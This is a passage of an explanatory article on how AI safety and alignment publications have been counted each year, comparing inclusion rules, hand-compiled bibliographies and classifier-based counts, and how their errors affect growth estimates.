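# Growth in the yearly number of AI alignment and safety publications

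## Deciding what counts as an AI safety publication

AI safety is the research field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. Alignment is the part of it that tries to get systems to pursue what their designers and users intend. The field includes very different kinds of work. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lists speculative theory about advanced systems and human interests, technical work on making models withstand hostile inputs, attempts to interpret models' inner workings, tests for dangerous capabilities and, increasingly, proposals for governing AI.

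Since 2016, several people and institutes have tried to count the AI safety publications that appear each year. For overlapping years, their totals range from under a hundred to several thousand. Much of the gap comes from what each counter decided beforehand to include.

AI safety work appears in several forms. A preprint is a paper that its authors post on a public server, usually arXiv, without waiting for peer review. A conference paper has passed review by other researchers, and in machine learning the big conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS above all) fill the role that journals fill in most sciences. Institutes and companies publish their own reports, or white papers. A good deal of alignment research has appeared only as posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The same work can appear in more than one form, so a count that includes both preprints and conference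 papers can count it twice. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers papers from twelve conferences and excludes preprints, partly because authors often post a paper on arXiv while they wait for a conference's decision.

Growth in safety publications can be measured by their yearly count, their annual growth rate, or their share of all AI papers, and these measures can show different trends. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 AI papers in one year, 10 of them on safety, and 4,000 five years later, 40 of them on safety. The count has quadrupled, and the annual growth rate, meaning the constant yearly rise that leads from 10 to 40, is about 32%. But the safety share, meaning safety papers divided by all AI papers, has stayed at 1%.

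Donors want these numbers to help them judge organisations they might fund, which is one reason Riedel and Deibel compiled theirs in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. Policymakers and journalists use them to argue about whether safety gets enough attention, and researchers use them to find neglected topics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that what counts as AI safety also affects who collaborates with whom, and whom the public and politicians treat as an expert.

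### Three rules for inclusion

No authority has defined what counts as an AI safety publication, so everyone who counts them has had to write their own rule. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the leading research repositories. CSET calls the term "AI safety" a "fuzzy catch-all".

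Riedel and Deibel's database covers research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. They include a paper if it is directly motivated by the challenge of making TAI turn out well and contributes something substantive to that challenge. They exclude it if its authors would probably have written it even without any concern about TAI. The paper need not mention TAI, because some researchers avoid the subject in print for the sake of appearances, and Riedel and Deibel did not want to penalise them. They also did not want to include every paper that is merely relevant to safety, because there are far too many.

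Some further conditions decide many cases in practice. A publication has to address other researchers, which rules out popular books but not Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which sold widely but has real research content. It also has to concern safety and not only capability. Work on self-driving cars generally doesn't count, but work on the foundations of decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) for artificial general intelligence generally does.

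This is close to the right test for a donor who worries about TAI, since it picks out research motivated by that worry. But authors seldom state their motives, and Riedel and Deibel concede that judging them is subjective. A reader without inside knowledge will be tempted to go by who employs the authors, and so to include a robustness paper from a laboratory with a safety team but exclude a nearly identical one by an unaffiliated student.

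Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, ran into a related difficulty when using language models to classify nearly 70,000 conference papers. Two models read titles and abstracts and judged whether safety or ethics was a real goal of a paper or a side note. They agreed 85% of the time, but they judged it a real goal in most papers, so much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46, and Silva treats this label as the study's weakest. (A measure less sensitive to lopsided labels gives 0.79.) The models only had to judge what a paper was for, which is easier than judging whether its authors would have written it without worries about TAI.

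The motive rule can also understate growth, because it disqualifies more of the field's work as the rest of the world takes up the field's problems. For commercial reasons, companies now need chatbots that follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. In 2017, perhaps only a researcher worried about AI would have written a paper on that subject. Today somebody would write it anyway, so a strict reading of the counterfactual test would exclude it.

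ETO defines AI safety research by its function, as research focused on making AI systems do their intended job, with "minimal adverse side effects", in real-world use. Where designers have not stated their intentions, ETO assumes good ones. It assumes, for example, that they do not want a self-driving car to kill people or a credit-scoring program to discriminate illegally, so research on preventing either one counts. The side effects must be direct, so an article on how mass use of AI might eventually destabilise certain kinds of government would not count.

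The rule usually covers robustness (whether a system holds up when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or hostile), explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human intentions, and monitoring and control. It usually excludes arguments about what counts as fair or ethical, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, research agendas, and studies of the research field itself, including counts of AI safety papers. Public-policy research is less likely to qualify because it generally addresses other people's incentives rather than the systems themselves. In ETO's example, an article arguing that AI developers should favour utilitarian ethics probably does not count, while an article on specific methods for making a system adhere to utilitarian values probably does.

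An annotator can apply the function rule to any text, regardless of who wrote it, and the rule captures useful work by people who have never heard of TAI. But the resulting total includes a great deal of research that donors do not mean by safety if their concern is existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias among its notable clusters. The rule can also exclude work that arguably belongs in the count. Roytburg and Miller credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, with turning philosophical worries into a technical programme, but the paper is a research agenda, so the function rule, read literally, might well exclude it.

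A conference tracker released in 2026 sorts papers by topic. It assigns every paper accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 to exactly one of four classes: AI safety (frontier and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Only the first class counts as safety.

Classes like these need borders, and Silva, whose study uses nearly the same four, spells them out:

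- Interpretability research that yields general insight into how models represent or reason is safety, even if the model is a toy. Explanations meant for the people whom a system affects are ethics.
- Social bias in language models is ethics, unless the authors study it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models.
- Methods for protecting privacy during training are ethics, while attacks that extract training data from a large language model are safety.
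- Adversarial robustness is reliability for narrow vision models and safety for language models and agents.

Silva describes definitions as a design choice, and a comparison in the same study suggests how much that choice affects the count. Roytburg and Miller had sorted papers from many of the same conferences using a broader definition of safety that includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. Silva matched 1,882 papers that they had labelled safety, and only 27.3% stayed in that class, compared with 81.1% of their ethics papers that stayed in ethics. Another 31.0% of the safety papers moved to reliability because Silva's definition of safety is narrower. The reason is less clear for the 32.1% that moved to general machine learning. Silva says these papers use safety vocabulary in some other sense, so loose sorting may explain part of the gap, along with the broader definition.

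Anyone can check a topic rule against an abstract, and the rule keeps work on ordinary reliability out of the safety count. Silva also chose the narrow class because it matches the risks that trigger action under AI companies' own safety frameworks. But the boundaries of the class are unclear, and one of them divides a single research area. Under Silva's definition, a group that studied attacks on image classifiers in 2019 and on chatbots in 2025 has entered the safety literature without changing its line of work. Shifts like this presumably account for some of the growth in any count of this kind.

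Five invented publications bring out the differences. The verdicts follow from the wording of the rules, with Silva's borders filling in the topic column.

| Publication | By motive | By function | By topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-examples paper: tiny changes to a photo make an image classifier misread it | Out: people write these without TAI in mind | In: robustness | Out: reliability (in, if the target is a language model) |
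| Fairness audit of a bank's lending model | Out: same reason | In: unwanted bias | Out: ethics and fairness |
| Interpretability paper on the inner workings of a language model | **No clear answer:** depends on why the authors wrote it | In: explainability | In: general insight into models |
| Forum post on decision theory for very capable AI | **No clear answer:** right subject, but a post must also be notable | **No clear answer:** probably out, since the link to deployed systems is indirect | In by subject, but no conference will ever list it |
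| AI governance report | In, if concern about TAI prompted it | **No clear answer:** governance measures are in, policy research mostly out | **No clear answer:** safety and ethics each have a governance branch |

None of the five clearly counts under all three rules, though the interpretability paper comes closest. The scholarly collection that CSET describes draws on publication databases and arXiv, so it would also miss a post that exists only on a forum, even if the post fit the definition.

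### The dispute over breadth

In 2024 Semafor reported ETO's estimate that safety made up only about 2% of AI research. The article noted that the researchers had chosen the broader definition of safety, which covers matters such as bias, and that some people in the field had criticized this widening of the term while others had praised it. Its writer used the figure to argue that officials who care about AI safety would probably accomplish more by funding basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive AI bill.

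The critics object to broadening the term "AI safety", and their objection also applies to a broad count of publications. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade. He thinks keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different projects that need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, would also prefer people to name their particular concern. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputes that the term was originally narrow. She says academic researchers and companies' trust-and-safety teams worked with a broad notion from the start, and the UK's AI Safety Institute then tried to narrow it.

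Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue on philosophical grounds for a broad definition. Under their "Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They argue that work on bias, misinformation and privacy is continuous with the work the field has treated as central, and that people who set priorities should compare projects on their merits instead of sorting them by label first. Their definition is broader than ETO's rule, which excludes most privacy research. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies a similar rule to 210 benchmarks, including those on privacy and ethics. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) also resists equating safety research with existential risk, but does not dismiss that risk.

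Anyone counting publications can avoid the dispute by publishing a separate subtotal for each area, which also gives the areas the different names Yudkowsky asks for. The dispute is harder to avoid for someone running an institute, because one name tends to mean one budget and one list of invited experts. Silva suggests that readers who prefer the broader definition add the reliability class back in.

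ETO warns that its definition of AI safety research is "broad by design" and that readers with something more specific in mind may be looking at a different body of research. Its 2025 update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, repeats the warning. The definition also excludes research agendas and much of the policy research that some existential-risk donors fund, so the resulting percentage is not an upper limit on the work such donors care about.

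### What one publication is

Items that pass any of these rules vary in size. Riedel and Deibel's database counts a book, a doctoral thesis, a conference paper and a blog post as one item each. They left posts out of their main analysis, partly because they considered a typical post a smaller unit of research than a typical paper, and partly because their coverage of posts was haphazard. Including posts would have turned a fall in technical safety work between 2019 and 2020 into a rise. For AI Impacts, an organisation that publishes much of its research on a blog and a wiki, they included only featured articles.

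Other compilers use different criteria. The research group Arb Research covers papers and blog posts in its 2025 review of the field, but not private documents, tweets or code. It admits that the review mostly captures work that someone could already write a paper about. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 database, began without forum posts, and its creator was still working out how to add them.

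Counting each paper as a fixed number of posts would help in principle, but any number would be arbitrary, since some posts are a few paragraphs of speculation and others are longer than a conference paper. Without such a conversion, a change in the format a group uses can look like a change in how much it produces. If a group that wrote ten posts a year switches to writing two long papers, its yearly total falls by 80% in a count that includes both formats and rises from zero to two in a count of papers alone.

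## Counting by hand from reviews, a newsletter and a bibliography

People made the earliest yearly counts by reading the publications, or at least enough of each to judge it. Taken at face value, some of these counts show the field shrinking in years when its funding and staff were growing.

### Larks' reviews

Near the end of each year from 2016 to 2021, an investment professional who posts online as Larks published a long review of that year's research on AI risk. The first was *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. Larks wrote for donors and tried to judge what each organisation had produced and compare it with its budget, much as a securities analyst would assess a company.

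The reviews therefore cover one organisation at a time. Larks relied mostly on public information, emailed the organisations a few questions, showed them drafts, and gave each paper worth discussing its own paragraph. Because the reviews appeared in December, each covered the year from the start of the previous December to the end of November. In the 2016 edition, Larks also asked whether AI researchers with no concern for safety would have written a given paper anyway. Larks used this question to judge a paper's value, while Riedel and Deibel later used a similar one to decide what to admit to their database.

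Larks did not present the reviews as a count of publications, but they end with lists of sources that can be counted. The 2018 list has 142 entries, the 2020 list has 108, and the 2021 list has 118 (117 without a paper that appears twice). By this count, output fell by about a sixth between 2018 and 2021, yet Larks wrote in both 2020 and 2021 that the field was still growing in both funding and number of researchers.

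Part of the fall may come from differences in what the lists include. In 2020 and 2021 Larks listed only articles that had their own paragraph. The 2018 list has no stated rule, and it includes OpenAI's charter and a 1974 economics paper on crime and punishment. The lists also include work outside AI, since Larks covered some work on other threats to humanity. The 2018 list has papers on nuclear war and asteroids, and the 2021 list has an institute's statement on the attack on the US Capitol.

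A bigger problem is that one reader has limited time. Larks conceded that the reviews understated the output of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) far more than anyone else's. They would cover a small organisation's only report, but included just a sample of the many publications by CHAI's academics. If other organisations grew to CHAI's size, more of their work would go unlisted too, so a count of Larks' entries will tend to understate growth. In 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, one of the field's main research groups, asked Larks to leave it out, so a total for that year would not be comparable with the others.

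*Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* says Larks evaluated "a large fraction" of that year's alignment research. This is plausible for the organisations Larks followed but much harder to judge for research done elsewhere.

By 2021 Larks had more research to cover in the annual review and less time to do it. Larks was also spending more of that time collecting scattered information and less analyzing it, and was considering hiring a research assistant for the next edition. A reader asked for a 2022 review, but none appeared. The yearly "Shallow review" posts, which began in 2023 and sort work by research agenda, have since taken over much of this role. Arb Research's 2025 review is part of that series. One person reviewing the field would now have far more to read, since Silva found 1,282 safety papers at major conferences in 2025, about eleven times the length of Larks'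 last list.

### Weak papers and unpublished work

Larks doubted that more papers meant more progress. The field's growing respectability had attracted many new researchers and, Larks complained, "a considerable amount of low-quality work". Many papers amounted to suggestions to teach ethics to machines using machine learning, and peer review seemed very bad at filtering them out.

This is a fair objection to any simple count. Riedel and Deibel's quality bar, for example, admits anything arXiv would accept. If weak papers made up a rising share of the total, the count would overstate the growth in useful research. But Larks never estimated that share, so it's not possible to correct a growth figure for it. Larks also reported disagreeing with respected colleagues about which papers were worthless, and sometimes being persuaded that work that had seemed admirable was bad, so a count adjusted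 for quality would depend heavily on who judged the papers.

Citation counts are also hard to interpret. Riedel and Deibel collected them for nearly every paper that could have them, but warn that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. Borderline papers, such as those on interpretability or self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can dominate the rankings. New papers have also had less time to collect citations, so yearly totals would be lower for recent years even in a healthy field.

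Some research never produces a publication. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that works on the mathematical foundations of safe AI, announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Larks found that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year, apart from some blog posts and joint papers. MIRI's budget for 2019 was an estimated $4.8 million.

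Larks saw the case for secrecy, because some safety results might also help people build dangerous systems. But an organisation that had found nothing would look the same from outside as one keeping its results secret, and Larks did not want to fund groups simply because they said their work was important and secret. For the same reason, the fall in MIRI's publications to nearly zero does not show how much research it did.

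MIRI's figures were ambiguous even before the new policy. In 2017 it named several posts on its own research forum among its main achievements. Larks gave credit only for finished papers, and noted that MIRI seemed to have had a poor year by this standard, but that a reader who counted the posts might think its research was speeding up.

### The Alignment Newsletter

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, started the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018 to summarise new papers and posts. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) included 420 of its summaries in a large collection of alignment writing. They do not break that total down by year, and yearly counts would depend as much on what Shah chose to summarise as on how much the field published.

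Shah found material through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and a tool that recommends arXiv papers, and said Twitter was becoming less useful for this. In a retrospective after three years, Shah reported becoming more selective, so the number of summaries could fall while the number of papers rose. Shah also called Larks' 2020 review a stark demonstration of how much work the newsletter did not cover. The newsletter has been more useful to other people counting papers, who searched it for ones they had missed.

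### The apparent fall of 2020

Riedel and Deibel came closer to a proper yearly count. They aimed for near-complete coverage of papers, books, theses and white papers produced since 2016 by 17 organisations with at least some focus on safety, and collected about 360 items. They asked the organisations for lists of their work, and searched websites, earlier reviews and bibliographies. They generally assigned a paper to an organisation if its authors gave that organisation as an affiliation or acknowledged its funding.

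The compilers divided the work into technical safety, which is about designing and understanding AI systems, and meta safety, which covers subjects such as forecasting, governance and deployment strategy. The number of technical safety papers fell in 2020, which surprised them, but the number of meta safety papers did not.

| Technical safety items | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 |
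| Papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| Papers from elsewhere (second row minus first) | 19 | 32 |
| Figure given for web content | 125 | 161 |

The post is unclear about whether the last row covers only web items or both web items and papers, but the combined total rises either way.

The pandemic does not easily explain the fall. Most of the fall was in conference papers, which fits that explanation, but meta safety conference papers increased in the same year, and the pandemic would presumably have affected those too. The fall occurred at many organisations, including the four largest contributors of technical papers (CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI).

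Reporting lag, the delay before a year's publications reach the lists that counters use, probably explains part of it. Researchers have to tell their organisation about a paper before the organisation can tell anyone else, and a review cannot include papers that came out after it. Riedel and Deibel published their figures on 22 December 2020, before the year had ended. They thought the effect might be large, but noted that it should have reduced the meta safety count as well. Lag could still explain the difference if technical papers took longer to reach the lists, but this can't be tested with the database.

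The way Riedel and Deibel dated papers should have had the opposite effect. They dated a preprint by its first appearance, then replaced that with the publication date once a journal or conference published it. Suppose researchers release 100 preprints every year, and half of them are published a year later. At the end of 2020, the database would list 150 papers for 2020, made up of that year's 100 preprints and 50 from 2019. It would list only 100 for 2019, which gained 50 papers from 2018 and lost 50 to 2020. Output would appear to have grown by 50% in the newest year even though it was constant.

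Apart from some blog posts, for example, everything the database lists from MIRI for 2020 had first appeared as a preprint several years earlier. One of these, "Cheating Death in Damascus", had been available since at least 2017. If such re-dating raised the 2020 total, then lag or a real decline has to explain a shortfall larger than the 23 papers in the table's first row.

Some research may also have moved outside the safety organisations. Papers from elsewhere rose from 19 to 32, offsetting more than half of the fall. Some researchers may have switched from papers to posts. But Riedel and Deibel trusted their count of outside papers less, because they could ask organisations for lists but had to find most other papers by searching through reviews. They also had less trust in their count of posts.

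With only 50 papers in a year, a handful of decisions about which papers to include would also noticeably change the trend. When a commenter pointed out missing papers by Hendrycks, Wong and Cohen, one of the compilers added them, but guessed that the next review would remove them because their motivation was too near-term. Riedel and Deibel found no satisfactory explanation for the fall, and they declined to analyse how individual organisations' output had changed over time until they had one.

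### A second look at arXiv

In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues assembled a much larger collection that included papers, books, blogs, interview transcripts and wikis. They used 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers to measure growth. The yearly number of articles rose from under 20 in 2017 to over 400 by 2022.

Some of this rise comes from the choice of sources. The Alignment Forum opened only in 2018. Kirchner and colleagues treated the more than 28,000 posts they took from LessWrong, an older and broader forum, as comparison material, so an author who moved from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum could add to the apparent growth without writing any more. Changes in a few people's habits could also move the total, since the five most prolific authors account for up to 444 of the 988 articles in the group on the foundations of alignment.

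The forum kept growing, but the number of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019. This result doesn't independently confirm what Riedel and Deibel had found, because Kirchner and colleagues started from Riedel and Deibel's bibliography. They extended it by hand, using Larks' 2021 review, the Alignment Newsletter, another researcher's reading list and papers they found themselves. Riedel and Deibel had also drawn on Larks and the newsletter, and Larks used the newsletter to find papers. If one of these compilers overlooked a paper, the others were more likely to miss it too.

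Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to look for more. They converted each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used these to train it to distinguish the alignment papers in their collection from other papers that those papers cited. This is a fairly demanding test, because authors tend to cite work on similar subjects. When checked on material less similar to the training papers, the classifier reliably rejected quantum physics papers and accepted Alignment Forum posts.

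They then ran it on every paper in cs.AI, arXiv's artificial intelligence section, and kept those that scored above 75%. They had picked this cutoff by looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts and inspecting individual papers. The drop disappeared, and the number of alignment papers on arXiv rose about as fast as the number of posts on the forum.

So the fall in their arXiv collection probably came from how they gathered it. A search that treats every year alike shows a trend better than a bibliography whose compilers worked hardest on the years before 2020. Incomplete collection also seems the most likely main cause of the fall in Riedel and Deibel's numbers.

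The size of the corrected total is much less certain. The classifier's AUC was 0.75, meaning it scored a random alignment paper above a random cited paper about three times in four. Kirchner and colleagues did not report precision at their cutoff, so it is unclear how many of the accepted papers were about alignment. The search added 4,621 papers to the 707 they had gathered by hand. Either the hand search missed most of the field or the classifier accepted many papers that a human reader would have rejected, and both are probably true to some extent.

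The classifier also ignored where authors worked and why they wrote, so it can't show whether the 17 safety organisations produced fewer technical papers in 2020, and it doesn't explain why their meta safety output didn't also fall.

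## Counting with classifiers

Kirchner and colleagues used a classifier only to fill gaps, while others have counted entirely with software. Software can cover collections that nobody has time to read, but it also makes mistakes, some of which look like growth in the number of publications.

### Keyword searches

The simplest automated count is a database search. For *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (2025), Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan searched Scopus, a large commercial index of academic publications, for items with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 608 items up to June 2025, including 10 from 2017, 38 from 2020, 86 from 2023 and 198 from 2024. Such a search probably has high precision (the fraction of accepted items that belong) but clearly has low recall (the fraction of relevant items that it finds). Only 17 of the 608 came from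 NeurIPS, while the conference tracker found 370 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 alone. Some of the rise may come from researchers adopting the phrase "AI safety" for work they would have done anyway.

Broader keywords have the opposite problem. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, two researchers searched Scopus and another index, Web of Science, for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". This search and a smaller one through citations gave 2,783 candidates, and after reading they kept 383, about one in seven. Some of the rejected papers did concern safety, but only in one narrow application. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) wrote 13 queries for separate subfields and adjusted them until about 90% of a sample of the results were on topic. Sampling the results measures precision but not recall, because the papers a query missed are not among its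 results.

### ETO's classifier

ETO's count starts from a much larger collection. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its Merged Academic Corpus holds over 280 million scholarly articles from five sources, including arXiv, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The same paper often appears in several of these, so a program merges records that match on any two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a permanent identifier), or on one of these plus the year or the authors' surnames. The merged record takes the earliest year that any source gives, so a paper stays in the year it first appeared if its preprint and published version merge correctly. This avoids the re-dating that may have inflated Riedel and Deibel's figure for 2020.

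A first model then picks out the AI papers. ETO trained it on arXiv papers, which already have subject tags from their authors and editors, and ran it on everything since 2010 with an English title or abstract. The safety count therefore excludes any safety paper that this model doesn't classify as AI research, and any that exists only in Chinese. Half the records in the corpus have no abstract, so the model sometimes has to classify a paper by its title alone.

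To train a second model to identify safety research, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them using the same written definition, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. Some of the classifier's apparent errors must therefore be papers that a second reader would have labelled as the classifier did.

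A few thousand examples is not many for training, so ETO used weak supervision, in which people write many crude rules and software combines them. A rule might label a paper "safety" whenever its abstract mentions adversarial examples. Of ETO's final 83 rules, 69 look for keywords, text patterns or ranges of publication dates, and 14 depend on which group of similar papers an article falls into. ETO kept only rules with at least 74% precision on a development set. On average, about five rules labeled each paper in that set, and they conflicted on roughly a tenth of the papers.

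ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles, and the software turned the rules' votes into rough labels for training. ETO then used these labels to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each clue a weight and adds up the weights to estimate how likely a paper is to be about safety. ETO ran the finished classifier on all the English-language AI articles in the corpus.

The rules that use dates could distort measurements of growth. Recent AI papers may well be more likely to concern safety, so the date is a reasonable clue when classifying a single paper. But a classifier that has learned this clue will flag more papers in recent years even if the content of papers has not changed. ETO does not report how many of the 69 rules use dates, or how much they influence the final model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

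ETO tested the classifier on labelled papers that it had set aside:

- Precision was 73.1%. Of every 100 papers the classifier flagged, staff had marked about 73 as safety.
- Recall was 79.8%. Of every 100 papers that staff had marked as safety, the classifier flagged about 80.
- F1 was 76.3%. This is the harmonic mean of the other two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it drops sharply if either one is low.

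F1 is handy for ranking classifiers. For correcting a count, precision and recall are more useful, because they separate false alarms from misses.

### Language models as classifiers

The conference tracker used a general-purpose language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, instead of training a classifier. The model was given written definitions of four classes and used them to classify 55,794 papers by title and abstract, covering ICLR and ICML up to 2026 and NeurIPS up to 2025. It also sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields, such as interpretability and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and scored how central safety was to each paper. Changing the definition of safety only requires editing the prompt and running the model again, whereas ETO would have to relabel papers and rewrite rules.

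The makers published their prompts, code and labels, along with the model's stated reasoning for every paper, so anyone can look up a label and dispute it. Their announcement gives no precision or recall. They revised the prompt until they considered the results fair, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than testing the final prompt on papers that people had labelled independently. Readers who need error rates can look in the project's public repository or check a sample of the published labels by hand.

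Silva ran a similar count on ten conferences and checked it more thoroughly. The first prompt told the model to keep doubtful papers, and the model kept 3,172 as safety papers. Using a longer second prompt, it confirmed 2,182 of them. A model from a different company repeated the work on samples, and the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage. One author then read every paper on which the models disagreed about a label that mattered to the findings. In 30 first-stage disputes, the author sided with the study's model 12 times, and in the other 18 that model had kept a paper it should have dropped. In 34 disputes over whether safety or ethics was a real goal of the paper, the author sided with the study's model 29 times.

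This is good evidence that the labels don't depend much on the choice of model, but weaker evidence that they are right. Nobody read the papers on which both models agreed, and language models may share some mistakes because they learn from much of the same text.

The tracker also misses everything outside the main programmes of its three conferences, including workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts. Its makers acknowledge that a large part of safety research appears in these other forms. They found only 9 papers on control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Researchers may mostly publish that work elsewhere, or the model used to sort the papers may have put some of it under neighbouring subfields such as monitoring, since each paper is assigned only one subfield.

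The 2026 database *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* includes preprints, but the way its creator collected papers makes it unsuitable for measuring growth. The creator began with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude read those it confidently judged to be about safety. A paper from 2020 can hardly cite work from 2023, so the more recent the starting papers are, the fewer early papers this method can find. The creator is certain that some papers are missing, especially from 2020 and 2021. These gaps matter little for a search tool, which is what the creator wanted, but they would make a yearly count start too low and rise too fast.

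### Correcting a total

The true number of safety papers is the number flagged times precision divided by recall. If a classifier with the precision (73.1%) and recall (79.8%) that ETO measured flags 1,000 papers, then 731 of them are actually about AI safety. Those 731 are 79.8% of all the safety papers, so the true total would be 731 / 0.798, or about 916. This is only about 8% lower than the flagged count, because the false positives and the missed papers nearly cancel.

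That holds only if precision is the same in the whole collection as in the test, which is doubtful because precision depends on how common safety papers are. ETO drew its labelled articles partly from conferences and workshops with a safety focus, so safety papers were common in the test. ETO also reports an F1 of 82.5%, averaged over safety and non-safety papers, which implies that safety papers made up about 31% of the test set and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the non-safety papers (its false-positive rate).

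In 1,000 papers with that mix, the classifier correctly flags about 247 of the 309 safety papers and wrongly flags about 91 of the other 691, which gives a precision of 73%. But ETO estimates that only about 2% of AI research concerns safety. In 1,000 papers with 20 on safety, the classifier with the same error rates would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag about 129, for a precision of 11%.

ETO's classifier can't be doing this badly overall, because it would then flag about 14% of all AI papers, and it flags only about 2%. The non-safety papers in the test were presumably harder to classify than average, since ETO had selected the articles as potentially related to safety. Most AI papers are obviously about something else and are easy to reject.

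So the false-positive rate in the whole collection must be far below 13%, but even at that level, small differences have a large effect on precision and the estimated count. Suppose the classifier flags 2,000 of every 100,000 AI papers and recall stays at 79.8%. If the false-positive rate is about 0.55%, precision stays at 73%. If the rate is 1%, precision falls to about 51%, and the true count is 63% of the number flagged. ETO's published scores are compatible with either rate.

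### When errors look like growth

If a classifier's precision and recall stay constant, each year's count is off by the same factor, so the growth rate is unaffected. But a constant false-positive rate can distort the growth rate, because it produces more false positives as the collection grows, and the AI literature has been growing fast.

In a hypothetical example, researchers publish 2,000 real safety papers every year while the number of AI papers doubles. The classifier's recall stays at 80% and its false-positive rate stays at 1%.

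| Invented figures | First year | Last year |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Real safety papers | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Real safety papers flagged (80%) | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Other papers flagged (1%) | 1,980 | 3,980 |
| Flagged count | 3,580 | 5,580 |
| Precision | 45% | 29% |

The flagged count rises by 56%, and none of this is real growth.

False alarms can also hide growth. They increase in line with the whole collection, so they pull the measured growth rate up or down towards the collection's own. In Silva's two-stage classification, for example, the share of papers that passed the lenient first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the confirmed share in every year. Silva takes this steady gap as a sign that the lenient screen did not create the trend. That is right about the trend's direction, but the gap affects the growth multiple. The confirmed safety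 share rose about 13-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 0.5% to 6.4%. Adding 1.5 points to both figures gives a rise from 2% to 7.9%, which is only about fourfold. A growth multiple calculated from a low starting point therefore depends heavily on how strict the classifier was in the early years.

The conference tracker is less exposed to this problem. It labelled only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety in 2019, so its false-positive rate that year was at most about 0.33%. At that rate, about 41 of the 744 papers it labelled as safety in 2025 would be false positives, which would explain very little of its growth. The rate may have risen, though, because many papers about chatbots now use words like "alignment" and "safety" in passing, which gives a model more chances to mislabel papers than it had in 2019.

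Hand-checking a random sample of flagged papers from the first and last years would show whether the classifier's precision changed. The same people should label both samples using the classifier's written definition, with the papers shuffled and the dates hidden, because anyone who expects growth may be more generous to recent papers. Multiplying each year's flagged count by that year's precision then gives the number of real safety papers the classifier found. In the invented example, this number is 1,600 in both years, so there was no growth. A sample of 200 papers per year would estimate each precision to within about 7 percentage points, which is enough to tell 45% from 29%.

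This would take a few people perhaps a week, and outsiders can do it. ETO's *Documentation* for its public overlay to OpenAlex, an open index of publications, describes a file that labels each AI paper in the index as safety research or not. The tracker's labels are also public.

The test does not detect a change in recall, which would also distort the measured growth. If a classifier learned the vocabulary of one period, it might miss more papers from another. One way to check is to take safety papers that people have already collected by hand, such as those in Riedel and Deibel's database, and see what fraction of each year's papers the classifier flagged. This takes less work than sampling the papers it rejected, because so few of those are safety papers. In the last year of the invented example, the classifier rejects 394,420 papers, of which 400 are safety papers, so a sample of 1,000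 would contain about one miss. Hand-collected lists over-represent well-known safety organisations, though, so a steady fraction would be weaker evidence about papers from elsewhere.

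## Working out growth rates and shares

ETO's yearly count of AI safety articles grew by about a third each year between 2017 and 2022, while the conference tracker's roughly doubled each year between 2019 and 2025. Their figures for AI safety's share of AI research also differ widely, though much of the difference disappears when they cover the same years.

### ETO's first two releases

ETO estimates that researchers published about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, and that yearly output grew 315% over the period. Growth of 315% means that the 2022 count was 4.15 times the 2017 count. The window contains six years but only five steps from the first year to the last, so the annual growth rate is the fifth root of 4.15, minus one:

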